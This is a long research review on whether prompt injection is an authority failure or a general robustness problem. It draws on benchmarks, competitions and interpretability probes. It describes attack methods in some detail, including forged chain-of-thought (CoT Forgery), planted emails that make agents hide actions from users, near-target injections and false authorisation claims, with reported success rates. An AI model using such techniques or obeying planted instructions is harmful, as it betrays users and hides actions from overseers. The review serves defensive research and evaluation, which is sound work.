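OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024 with a model based on GPT-3.5. They trained it to check whether a lower-ranking instruction supported or conflicted with the higher-ranking ones, rather than to reject every instruction in untrusted text, since some are harmless. The model did much better on many tests of prompt injection, but the researchers said it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

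Willison (2024) replied that "improved" was not good enough, because an attacker who fails will keep trying until something works. He has often said that 99% is a failing grade in application security. His objection is a good reason for a company not to rely on training alone, but it gives little support to the claim that injection is a separate failure, because researchers who see a single robustness problem make the same complaint about defences against jailbreaks.

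A better reply is that training can't supply missing information. A model can often learn to recognise a request for a weapon from its wording, but it can't learn from the words "forward the quarterly report" whether the manager or a stranger wrote them, because either could write that sentence. The application has to label the source, and the model has to use the label. If the application doesn't provide one, adversarial training on the text can't fix that fault. The single-category view is much stronger when the model has the correct label but is persuaded to ignore it, and experiments on how models perceive the roles of different passages are directly relevant to that case.

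### Results that would count against this view

If authority is a separate problem, a model's record of refusing dangerous requests should be a poor predictor of whether it will obey a planted one. Siu and colleagues expect an agent that is secure against jailbreaks to remain vulnerable to direct injection. Some correlation across models would still be compatible with this view, since developers who work hard on one problem may well work hard on the other. Stronger evidence against it would be a finding that training against jailbreaks alone also protected agents from plain requests in emails.

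On this view, plain requests should work without clever wording, and should still work when rephrased. Results from SEP, a 2024 dataset that Willison describes, fit this prediction. Each of its 9,160 cases hides a question inside text that a model is supposed to process, such as a question about London's river in a passage it has been asked to modernise. The models did very badly, and stronger ones such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse, presumably because they were better at noticing and answering the question. Greater capability should make a model less fragile, but it might lead a model that obeys the wrong people to obey them more. The models tested on SEP are now obsolete, however, and Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 resisted attacks far better than two small models, which suggests that the pattern has not lasted.

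If this view is right, a harness should also be able to stop most injections, even when attackers adapt, by tracing each tool call to the text that prompted it and blocking calls that the text's writer had no right to request. Users should still be able to jailbreak the model as easily as before. If injections succeeded almost as often despite accurate, enforced records of who wrote each piece of text, the view would be wrong about their cause.

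Under both views, some attacks will still succeed after training, so finding a few would not help to choose between them. If training alone stopped planted instructions, even against determined attackers, David C would be wrong that language models are inherently confusable. Willison's distinction would still hold, because it depends on whose text an application combines, not on whether anyone can make the combination safe.

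## Whether it is the same kind of failure

The two views might differ only in words. One way to check is to define each failure and see whether the forwarded sales report fits both definitions. Researchers have also begun to measure what happens inside a model when it follows a stranger's instruction, though this is harder to establish.

### Two formal definitions

The standard measure of robustness is the inner half of the adversarial-training formula that Zaremba and colleagues gave:

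max over *t* in *T* of *L*( *f*(*t*(*x*)), *y* )

As before, *T* is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input *x* without altering its correct answer *y*. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model *f*'s output is after a change *t*. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a model scores 0 only if no allowed change makes it answer wrongly.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, define the attack instead. With some letters changed to avoid a clash, their attacker seeks:

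sup over *a* in *V*ᵏ of Pr[ JUDGE(*R*, *O*) = true ], with *R* drawn from *M*(*C*, *a*)

*C* is the context that the model *M* receives, made up of the system prompt, the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The attacker writes a text *a* of *k* tokens from the vocabulary *V* and places it in the user's message (direct injection) or in the data (indirect injection). *R* is the model's response, which varies from run to run, so the formula uses a probability. *O* is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE returns "true" if the response achieves it in violation of the policy in force. "Sup" means the maximum here because the number of possible texts is finite, though there are about 10²⁵⁰ of them for 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000.

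If the loss is 1 whenever JUDGE returns "true", the injection formula is nearly a special case of the robustness formula. But the robustness formula also counts failures that give the attacker nothing, such as when a planted sentence merely garbles the manager's summary. The injection formula also makes explicit that someone must divide the context by authority and supply a policy before anyone can judge the response. Both steps are implicit in *y* in the robustness formula.

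### One sentence, two correct answers

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical document containing the line "Send the completed report to the address below." That line is content if the user wants a summary, but a command if the user wants the agent to carry out the document's instructions. If *x* is only the document, *y* therefore has two possible values, and the formula has no single answer to hold fixed.

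The correct response can also depend on the source. An email asking for details of a company's stock-market listing may be a legitimate request from a colleague or an attack by someone else. The system's policy determines which senders count as trusted, and Chang and colleagues add that even a trusted sender cannot authorise everything. They therefore use a nine-dimension scheme to classify each injection together with the user's task and the targeted system.

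Siu and colleagues formalise this dependence. They object to a widely used definition under which any data containing a prompt is an injection, since the prompt may come from someone entitled to give it. Their alternative starts from an "execution context" with six parts:

- the user's prompt
- the agent's steps so far
- its memory
- the state of the systems it is working on
- the sources that the system has authenticated
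- a map of which sources may access what

On this account security is, in their words, "a relational property between an action and a context".

A defender of the robustness view can reply that *x* was defined too narrowly. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider input with two parts. The trusted part holds the user's request and the system's instructions, and the untrusted part holds the content the task requires. The attacker can insert text only into the untrusted part, and the original task still determines what counts as correct.

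With this wider input, the sentence about the completed report appears in two different inputs, each with its own correct answer. Similarly, a photograph has one correct answer to "What animal is this?" and another to "What colour is it?" The sales report example also fits, since the manager's request is now part of *x*.

### What the wider definition loses

The wider definition works as notation, but it assumes the main idea of the authority view, so nobody can use it to show that authority is irrelevant. The correct response to the manager stays fixed only because of a rule that strangers may not direct her assistant, whereas the limit on pixel changes kept an image's correct answer fixed without any rule about authority.

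The wider definition also makes it harder to say what a robust model should do. An image classifier should give the same label after any change in *T*. But if a user tells an agent to follow a document, the agent should act differently when the document's instructions change, so *T* cannot include every edit to that document.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences from papers collected up to October 2025. They judged that 34 could not support tasks in which the user authorises an agent to act on what it finds, such as following the commands in a README file. These defences can still do well on benchmarks where the user's prompt fully specifies the task, because an agent loses little there by ignoring instructions in the content it reads.

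Wang and colleagues then built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task that depend on retrieved content, each with a matching attack. They ran it on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now long out of date. Some defences that check tool calls nearly eliminated two of the attacks, one that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool and one that abused the user's permission to follow a file. The same defences did little against attacks that changed an account number the agent had to copy, corrupted a calculation, or supplied a false fact that the user's instruction depended on. Progent, one of the strictest defences, also reduced the agent's success rate to below 30% on tasks without any attack.

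The attacks that got through are a problem for the authority view. Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a garden party if the forecast is for rain, and an attacker plants a false forecast. When the agent cancels the party, it is following the user's legitimate instruction. The attacker gave no order, so a harness that tracks who may give orders has nothing to block.

The robustness view technically covers this case, because the attacker's false forecast did not change the actual weather. But a model with no other forecast could hardly have done better.

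*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an example in which someone emails a request for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if the claim is true, but the email is identical either way. The robustness formula requires one correct answer for each input. Here the answer depends on a fact outside the input, so no model could get both cases right from the text alone.

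Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Each norm specifies a sender, a receiver, a subject, a type of information and the conditions for passing it on. They extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions, and describe many injections as giving a false value for one of these five elements. For example, a forged system label misstates the sender, while "ignore previous prompts" falsely claims authorisation.

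The paper concludes informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An agent that accepts unverified claims will sometimes be wrong, and one that rejects them all will turn away people who are telling the truth. This holds for an agent that must decide on the evidence it already has. An agent that can ask the head of department can avoid both errors, though with some delay, so the "always" in the paper's title is stronger than the argument supports.

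Another test measured how well agents respect the limits of what a user has delegated. It used 4,200 pairs of business emails written to differ in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two published injection detectors, which saw only the email, could not reliably tell the versions apart. Given one of each, they would have picked out the false claim 43% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

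Llama-3.3-70B sent replies in over 97% of cases when the user allowed them. When the user asked only for a summary, it should have sent none, but it replied to 54% of the emails that claimed permission and 50% of the neutral ones. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injections, did worse, replying to 88% and 85% respectively.

The false claim raised the error rate by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. Most of the error was already present with the neutral emails, which contained no attack. This looks more like a failure to identify what the user had delegated than fragility under attack. Still, the system prompt allowed action when appropriate, and acknowledging an email is far less serious than sending a sales report.

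In another of their experiments, the attacker mattered much more. An automated search for persuasive false context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of a fixed set of attacks. That result fits the robustness view just as well, because the attacker adapted to the target.

### Injections that resemble the task

An attacker can also ask for something close to what the user wants. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop, based on planning notes that give the start time as 10 a.m. One attacker inserts an instruction in the notes to drop the announcement and print "HACKED", while another inserts one to give the time as 11 a.m. A response that followed the second instruction would still look like a normal announcement.

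Gong and colleagues call the second kind of attack "near-target" injection. They tested seven models on language tasks from ten datasets and agent tasks from two benchmarks, with three attempts for each sample. In both settings, near-target attacks succeeded more often overall against every model than attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal. On the language tasks, the gap was 9 to 36 percentage points for attacks seeking incorrect answers and 2 to 17 for those seeking harmful ones. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 3.2% of the fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 36.7% of those seeking an incorrect answer.

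If models ignored commands in the notes because of where they came from, they would have resisted both kinds equally. The gap suggests that models partly judge an instruction by how well it fits the task. Relevance is often a sensible guide, but an attacker can imitate it. This pattern is well known from research on adversarial examples, where image classifiers also rely on features that usually accompany the right answer but that an attacker can fake.

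The workshop attack could also have worked without an instruction. If the attacker had written in the notes that the workshop had moved to 11 a.m., the assistant would probably have announced the wrong time. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not have prevented that.

### How models tell who is speaking

Role tags in an agent's context mark text as system instruction, user message, the model's own reasoning, its reply or tool output. These tags should help with at least the plain commands. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (March 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell investigated whether models' internal states follow them.

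They built probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. For training data, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five kinds of tag. They trained the probes to identify from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was identical, only the tags' effect on the activations could distinguish one version from another.

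For any new token, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability that a token belongs to the model's reasoning, or chain of thought, its "CoTness", and the probability that it belongs to a user message its "Userness".

They first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text. The reasoning still scored 83% when they removed all the tags, and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. Although the probe had learned only from tags, it responded to text that sounded like reasoning, whatever its tag.

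Ye and colleagues ran a larger test on four open-weight models and 200 real conversations. When they put users' messages inside tool tags, roughly where a command in a planted email would appear, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%.

They then tested whether an attacker could exploit this. In an attack they call CoT Forgery, the attacker adds a passage that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. They tried it on six OpenAI models in two settings:

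- **User messages:** Ye and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests. Raw requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0–4% of the time. With forged reasoning, success rose above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to 17–52% for three versions of GPT-5.
- **Tool outputs:** an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Over 100 pages, the command alone worked 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With forged reasoning, success rose to 56–70%.

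The style of a forged argument mattered much more than its quality. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When another model reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the target model's habits of phrasing, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing just the phrase "The user" reduced success from 61% to 42%.

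The probe readings changed along with the attack's success rate. Rewording reduced the forgeries' average CoTness from 79% to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

Ye and colleagues tested ordinary injections by keeping the malicious command fixed and varying the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates simply stated that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the command's Userness was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

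Several of these results are what one would expect under the single-category view. Small changes to a successful attack often made it fail, and correct labels did not prevent the attacks. Plain commands mostly failed, whereas the authority view implied that they should work without clever wording. However, the user's request had warned the agent about malicious commands.

Even so, the wording worked by changing the model's internal estimate of who was speaking, and altering a photograph of a cat has no comparable effect. The most natural reading is that these models are supposed to track authority but rely on fragile cues to do it. On that reading, the authority view describes the model's mistake, and the robustness view explains why an attacker can cause it so easily.

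### Whether role confusion is the cause

A probe can predict whether an attack will succeed without measuring what causes the success. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems by attacking them, examined this in a replication posted on the forum LessWrong. Mogford reproduced the direction of the main results using gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful prompts, then tried to change the model's activations directly.

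Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction had little effect on the attacks. Pushing them along a direction that Mogford had built to change compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak to show anything. Replacing the model's internal representation of a forgery with that of its reworded version cut the attacks' success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much.

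Other observations made Mogford doubt the causal explanation. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded forgeries lay outside the directions that the probe measures. Within a single style, the probe also no longer predicted which forgeries would succeed.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probe only measures role confusion and does not have to be part of the mechanism by which role confusion affects behaviour. The author said the 212 templates give better causal evidence because they kept the command the same and varied only the claim about its source, and conceded that rewording a forgery changes many things at once. The reply is persuasive about the templates, though stating that a command comes from the user might also increase compliance in some way the probe does not detect.

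Ye and colleagues also probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Their attacks worked on three models from other developers too, with success rates of 74% to 92%. But newer models have since appeared, and the researchers expect safety training to make this particular forgery easier to detect. The paper shows that the tested models were bad at distinguishing their own privileged text from untrusted input. Willison (2026) took it as confirmation of a broader claim, that models cannot make this distinction.

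Willison described separate evidence that models give extra weight to their own reasoning. Researchers got one model to reason about sending data to an outside server, then passed the encrypted record of that reasoning to another. The second model was much more likely to follow instructions in that record than instructions elsewhere. The researchers could not repeat the attacks after reporting them to the providers.

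### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

If role confusion were the whole explanation, a model that recognised an injection should not follow it. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, with 2,000 attacks on each and 1,000 harmless inputs.

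One detector, PIShield, is trained to detect the presence of an injection. On the Qwen model, it ranked a failed attack above a harmless input 90% of the time, but a successful attack only 64% of the time. For Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction to the untrusted text, the figures were 69% for failed attacks and 95% for successful ones. A detector adapted from the role probes also did better on successful attacks. On Gemma, each detector did better on the same kind of attack as it had on Qwen.

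The signs that an injection is present therefore differ from the signs that it is influencing the response. An obvious attack may be easy to recognise and refuse, while a subtler one gets through. Gupta and Tembey caution that their detectors may also have picked up differences in wording or length, and both their models are fairly small.

They also cite Dong and colleagues, who studied a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, at 634 steps where an agent had met an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. In a similar example from Ye and colleagues, the agent read a web page and noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, but forged reasoning on the same page overrode that judgment and the agent uploaded them.

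A model can misidentify who is speaking, or it can identify the speaker correctly but still act wrongly. Better source labels would help mainly with the first problem. The second also occurs when the attack comes from the user. *PVDetector* (2026), which studies attacks on single-purpose assistants, includes examples where a model writes that a request violates its policy but gives the unintended response anyway.

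### A cause shared with some jailbreaks

The role-confusion experiments support the idea of a shared cause, because forged reasoning worked both in a user's message and on a web page. It produced forbidden answers in the first case, which makes it a jailbreak, and made an agent upload a file of secrets in the second. Fixing how a model recognises its own reasoning should make both attacks harder.

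The shared cause does not account for every jailbreak, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. They studied only jailbreaks that imitate a more privileged role, and many do not. A manager who asks for a fake bank email as a scene from a novel is not pretending to be the system or the model. A model that always knew who had written each passage, and acted on that knowledge, could ignore the stranger's request for the sales report however it was worded. It could still write the manager's fake bank email, because that request really does come from her.

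## Whether resistance to other attacks carries over

A model could refuse to write the manager's fake bank email and still forward her sales report to a stranger. If robustness were a single underlying trait, a model that resisted one kind of attack would usually resist the others.

A model's rank among other models is a better guide than its failure rate to whether resistance carries over, because one test may be harder than another. A class can score lower in physics than in history while the same students come top in both.

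### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan AI ran the Arena, a three-week public competition, with several AI companies and the British and US government AI institutes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

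The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In one, a user asks for any urgent emails, and a planted marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. The target models ran in simulated settings, and all but three had extended reasoning switched off.

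Attackers succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, over about 12,000 attempts, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, over about 19,600. But attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rules favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew which tool call they had to cause. A stranger emailing the sales manager would know neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, but that bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants. When OpenAI rebuilt the Arena's scenarios and tested GPT-5.1 on them, human attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios and OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84%.

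More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With only 13 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2, though both models scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond. The developer seemed to matter more, with Claude and GPT models resisting attacks best.

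To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. They worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

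This is roughly what one would expect if models could be ranked on a single scale of resistance to planted instructions, with attacks that beat strong models also beating weak ones. The fit is imperfect, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst record in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse in the reruns. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

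The Arena did not test jailbreaks, so it cannot show whether this scale applies to them. But its most successful strategy was to fake the model's own reasoning, and Ye and colleagues had used the same strategy for jailbreaks, which gives some reason to expect an overlap.

### The same attacker through two channels

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests of direct and indirect prompt injection that used the same attacker, GPT-Red. GPT-Red wrote as the user in the direct tests, and its text reached the model through a tool in the indirect ones. It controlled one message in both kinds of test, and OpenAI measured the share of attempts that succeeded.

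TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that 0.05% of direct attempts and 3.77% of indirect attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The indirect rate is about 75 times as high.

Both tests involve someone overriding instructions that outrank their own, and both are prompt injection by Willison's definition. The gap between the results therefore falls within the authority view's category and doesn't support that view. It counts equally against summarising "respect for authority" or "robustness" in one number.

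The tests also differed in more than the channel, since the direct ones were chats and the indirect ones were agent tasks with different goals. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so both figures describe resistance to an attacker the model was trained against, and that training may have covered one channel better than the other. A gap remained in the next generation, at much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures equivalent to 0.01% for direct attempts and 0.21% for indirect ones.

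The GPT-5.6 card also allows a rough comparison with jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted GPT-Red's injections far better than GPT-5.5 did, but it did only about as well as GPT-5.5 on a test in which attackers adapted their jailbreaks over several turns. OpenAI ran the jailbreak test without its production safeguards. The uneven improvement counts somewhat against the single-category view, but OpenAI was still revising the jailbreak test and calls its results "directional rather than definitive".

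Success rates can also differ between channels within indirect injection. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists results for five models on *LivePI*, the benchmark with the planted email and the to-do file. *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* gives success rates of 2% to 20%, while *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* gives 100% for all five models. Fifteen cases are very few, but if the result holds up, a company that tested its assistant only on email would know little about how it behaves in a group chat.

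### One model on different surfaces

Anthropic reports attack success separately for each surface (the kind of environment an agent works in). Its figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, vary widely across surfaces. The coding and computer-use figures below come from VentureBeat, and the browser figures come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

| Surface | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
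|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Success in 200 attempts | 0% | Not needed |
| Graphical computer use, extended reasoning on | Success on one attempt | 17.8% | Not given |
| Graphical computer use, extended reasoning on | Success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser | Share of 148 tests | 80.4% | 7.4% |

VentureBeat describes the coding and computer-use results as the same attack moved to a different system. The attacks were almost certainly not identical, because an attacker can write in different places and damage different things in a code repository than on a desktop. Success rates in the Arena also varied by type of agent, though less dramatically. Across all its models, 2.5% of attempts succeeded against coding agents, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 4.8% against tool-calling agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, built from real transcripts,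 may have resembled the models' safety training.

Failure rates clearly do not carry over from one surface to another, though the ranking of models sometimes does. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview did best in both graphical computer use and the browser, Sonnet 4.6 came second, and Opus 4.6 was worst. But three models from one company are a small sample, and a later pair breaks the pattern. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Opus 5 had the best result on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, at 2.0% after 15 attempts. But in browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With both of Anthropic's added defences switched on, the rate for Opus 5 fell to zero.

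### How much attack strength explains

Any of these gaps could exist because one test used better attacks. Opus 4.5 shows how much the choice of attacks can matter. Attackers in the Arena succeeded against it on 0.5% of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The single-attempt rate was about nine times the Arena rate, for the same model and the same general kind of attack.

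Rates for one attempt and for many are also hard to convert into each other. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured 63% is much lower than 99%, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others hardly ever break, however often the attacker tries. Two models with the same single-attempt rate can therefore behave quite differently against a persistent attacker if one has a few severe weaknesses and the other has many slight ones.

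Better methods raise success rates for every kind of attack. CAISI's attacks on AgentDojo worked far more often once its testers had tailored them to the model. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) reports that on AgentDojo's office-chat tasks, the best existing automated method succeeded 58.3% of the time and the paper's own method 77.1%. The new method rewards an attack for moving the agent part of the way towards the attacker's goal. VentureBeat reports that jailbreak attempts on GPT-5.2 by the testing company Promptfoo succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in multi-turn conversations.

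Differences of that size could explain most gaps between tests by different groups, but they explain the two within-model comparisons less convincingly. Opus 4.6 faced 200 attempts in both coding and computer use, so the number of attempts cannot explain the gap between 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same attacker, GPT-Red, in both channels. But an attacker can be better at one task than another, and nobody has shown that the coding attacks were as well made as the computer-use attacks.

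Low scores can also mislead because an indirect attack usually succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's task. Zhu and Yang warn that a weak agent may look safe because it can't. On the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average but only 3.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. A spending limit had cut that model's runs short, and *INFUSE* warns against reading the figure as robustness. Failure to complete the attacker's task may also explain why indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against the two smaller GPT-5.6 models (3.32% and 2.94%) than against Sol.

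### From chat to agent

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues reported that models trained to refuse harmful requests in chat often carried them out when operating a web browser. In both cases the user, not a third party, made the request. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and two similar studies as evidence that safety training does not reliably transfer once a model has tools, memory and autonomy.

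The browser result supports a narrower conclusion than the one people sometimes draw from it, that attacks on agents are a separate problem. The person asking had the same authority in the chat as in the browser, so the authority view does not explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that developers had trained the models to refuse mainly in conversation, and the refusals did not generalise to sequences of clicks. That is an ordinary failure of robustness within a single kind of attack.

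The models in the 2024 study are obsolete, and agents now refuse far more often. HackerNoon's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that, without added safeguards, Opus 4.6 refused 88.3% of malicious computer-use requests, almost the same as Opus 4.5, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests in agent tasks and avoiding harmful actions. Neither company compares each agent task with the same request in chat, so their results don't show whether the gap between chat and agent refusals has closed.

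Refusals can be unstable even within chat. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) keeps a harmful request and its jailbreak fixed and changes only the surrounding context, for example by giving the model a persona. It argues that a single success rate, measured in the model's default state, is an incomplete measure of robustness. If resistance to one fixed jailbreak depends on the context, resistance to all attacks is unlikely to be a single stable trait.

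### What safety scores have in common

A more systematic approach is to give many models many tests and see how few underlying traits can account for the scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this with eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They used a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each prompt as an exam question:

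P(safe answer) = σ( *a*(θ − *b*) )

Here θ is the model's ability on the benchmark, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors in the benchmark ability scores of the 134 models with complete data. A single factor explained 47% of the variation and fit the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm. Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) and a moderate correlation with contextual harm (0.65). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so part of what looks like safety on these tests is a general reluctance to answer.

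None of the eight benchmarks tests prompt injection. The study is good evidence that "safety" in chat is not a single trait, but it doesn't show whether resistance to planted instructions belongs with any of the three factors. Someone who holds the single-category view could also object that most of these benchmarks measure a model's judgement on difficult requests, whereas robustness is about how much worse the model gets under attack.

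*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. On average, the jailbreak raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they recognised the jailbreak. The paper concludes that ordinary safety and jailbreak resistance are related but separate properties. The benchmark does not cover agents with tools.

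The closest thing to a direct test is an audit of agent-safety benchmarks by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, who are a different group from the builders of AgentPI. They ran the following tests, among others, on models released in 2024 and 2025:

- **InjecAgent:** 300 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in a tool's output.
- **AgentHarm:** 44 harmful tasks that the user asks an agent to carry out.
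- **StrongREJECT:** 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks, in chat.

After adjustment for general knowledge, models' rankings on AgentHarm agreed well with their rankings on the jailbreak test, with a correlation of 0.72 across 19 models. The same comparison for InjecAgent showed little agreement, with a correlation of 0.21 across 21 models, which was not statistically significant.

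Models may refuse less often as agents than in chat, as in the browser-agent result, but the higher figure shows that models that refuse jailbreaks in chat also tend to refuse harmful tasks as agents. Both tests measure how willing a model is to help a user who asks for something harmful. The correlation drops when a third party gives the instruction instead.

The published scores for the 18 models that completed both agent tests imply a rank correlation of about −0.24 between resisting planted instructions (InjecAgent) and refusing harmful tasks (AgentHarm), which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. GPT-4.1-nano had the best score on InjecAgent (0.94 out of 1) but only 0.42 on AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm (0.89) and the second-worst on InjecAgent (0.32).

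Llama's result may partly reflect limited ability, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and small models fail at many tasks. InjecAgent's scores also leave out unusable outputs, and usable ones made up as little as 39% of the total for one model. The attacks in these tests were fixed, not adapted to each model.

The small sample is another weakness. Wang, Han and colleagues had earlier found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and a test of recognising safe behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they extended the comparison to 18. For a similar analysis, they estimate that they would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62. They could easily have missed a moderate link between resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to planted instructions.

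They also couldn't check whether two injection tests agree, because only five models completed AgentDojo. If two tests of the same attack ranked models differently, a low correlation between injection and jailbreak results would only mean that the tests were noisy.

### What the correlations support

Resistance to attacks looks more like at least two partly separate abilities than like one. Models that refuse harmful requests in one setting tend to refuse them in another, and the Arena's transfer results suggest that resistance to planted instructions also carries over fairly well across scenarios. But the measured link between the two is weak, so a buyer choosing a model for an email assistant can't rely on a good jailbreak score to show that the model will ignore instructions planted in emails.

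The evidence does not establish that the two abilities are independent. The only direct correlations come from about 20 older models and fixed attacks, and they are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4 or 0.5. Low correlations also do not prove that authority is the cause, since equally striking gaps between surfaces appear among attacks that all come from third parties.

A better study would run jailbreaks, direct injections, indirect injections and ordinary adversarial examples on the same models. The same attackers would have the same number of attempts at each, and testers would report results with and without safeguards. They would also check that each agent could complete the harmful action when a legitimate user asked for it, so that an agent that lacked the ability was not counted as resistant. The study would need about 85 models to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation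 of 0.3. Testing that many is feasible in chat, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed, but expensive for agents.

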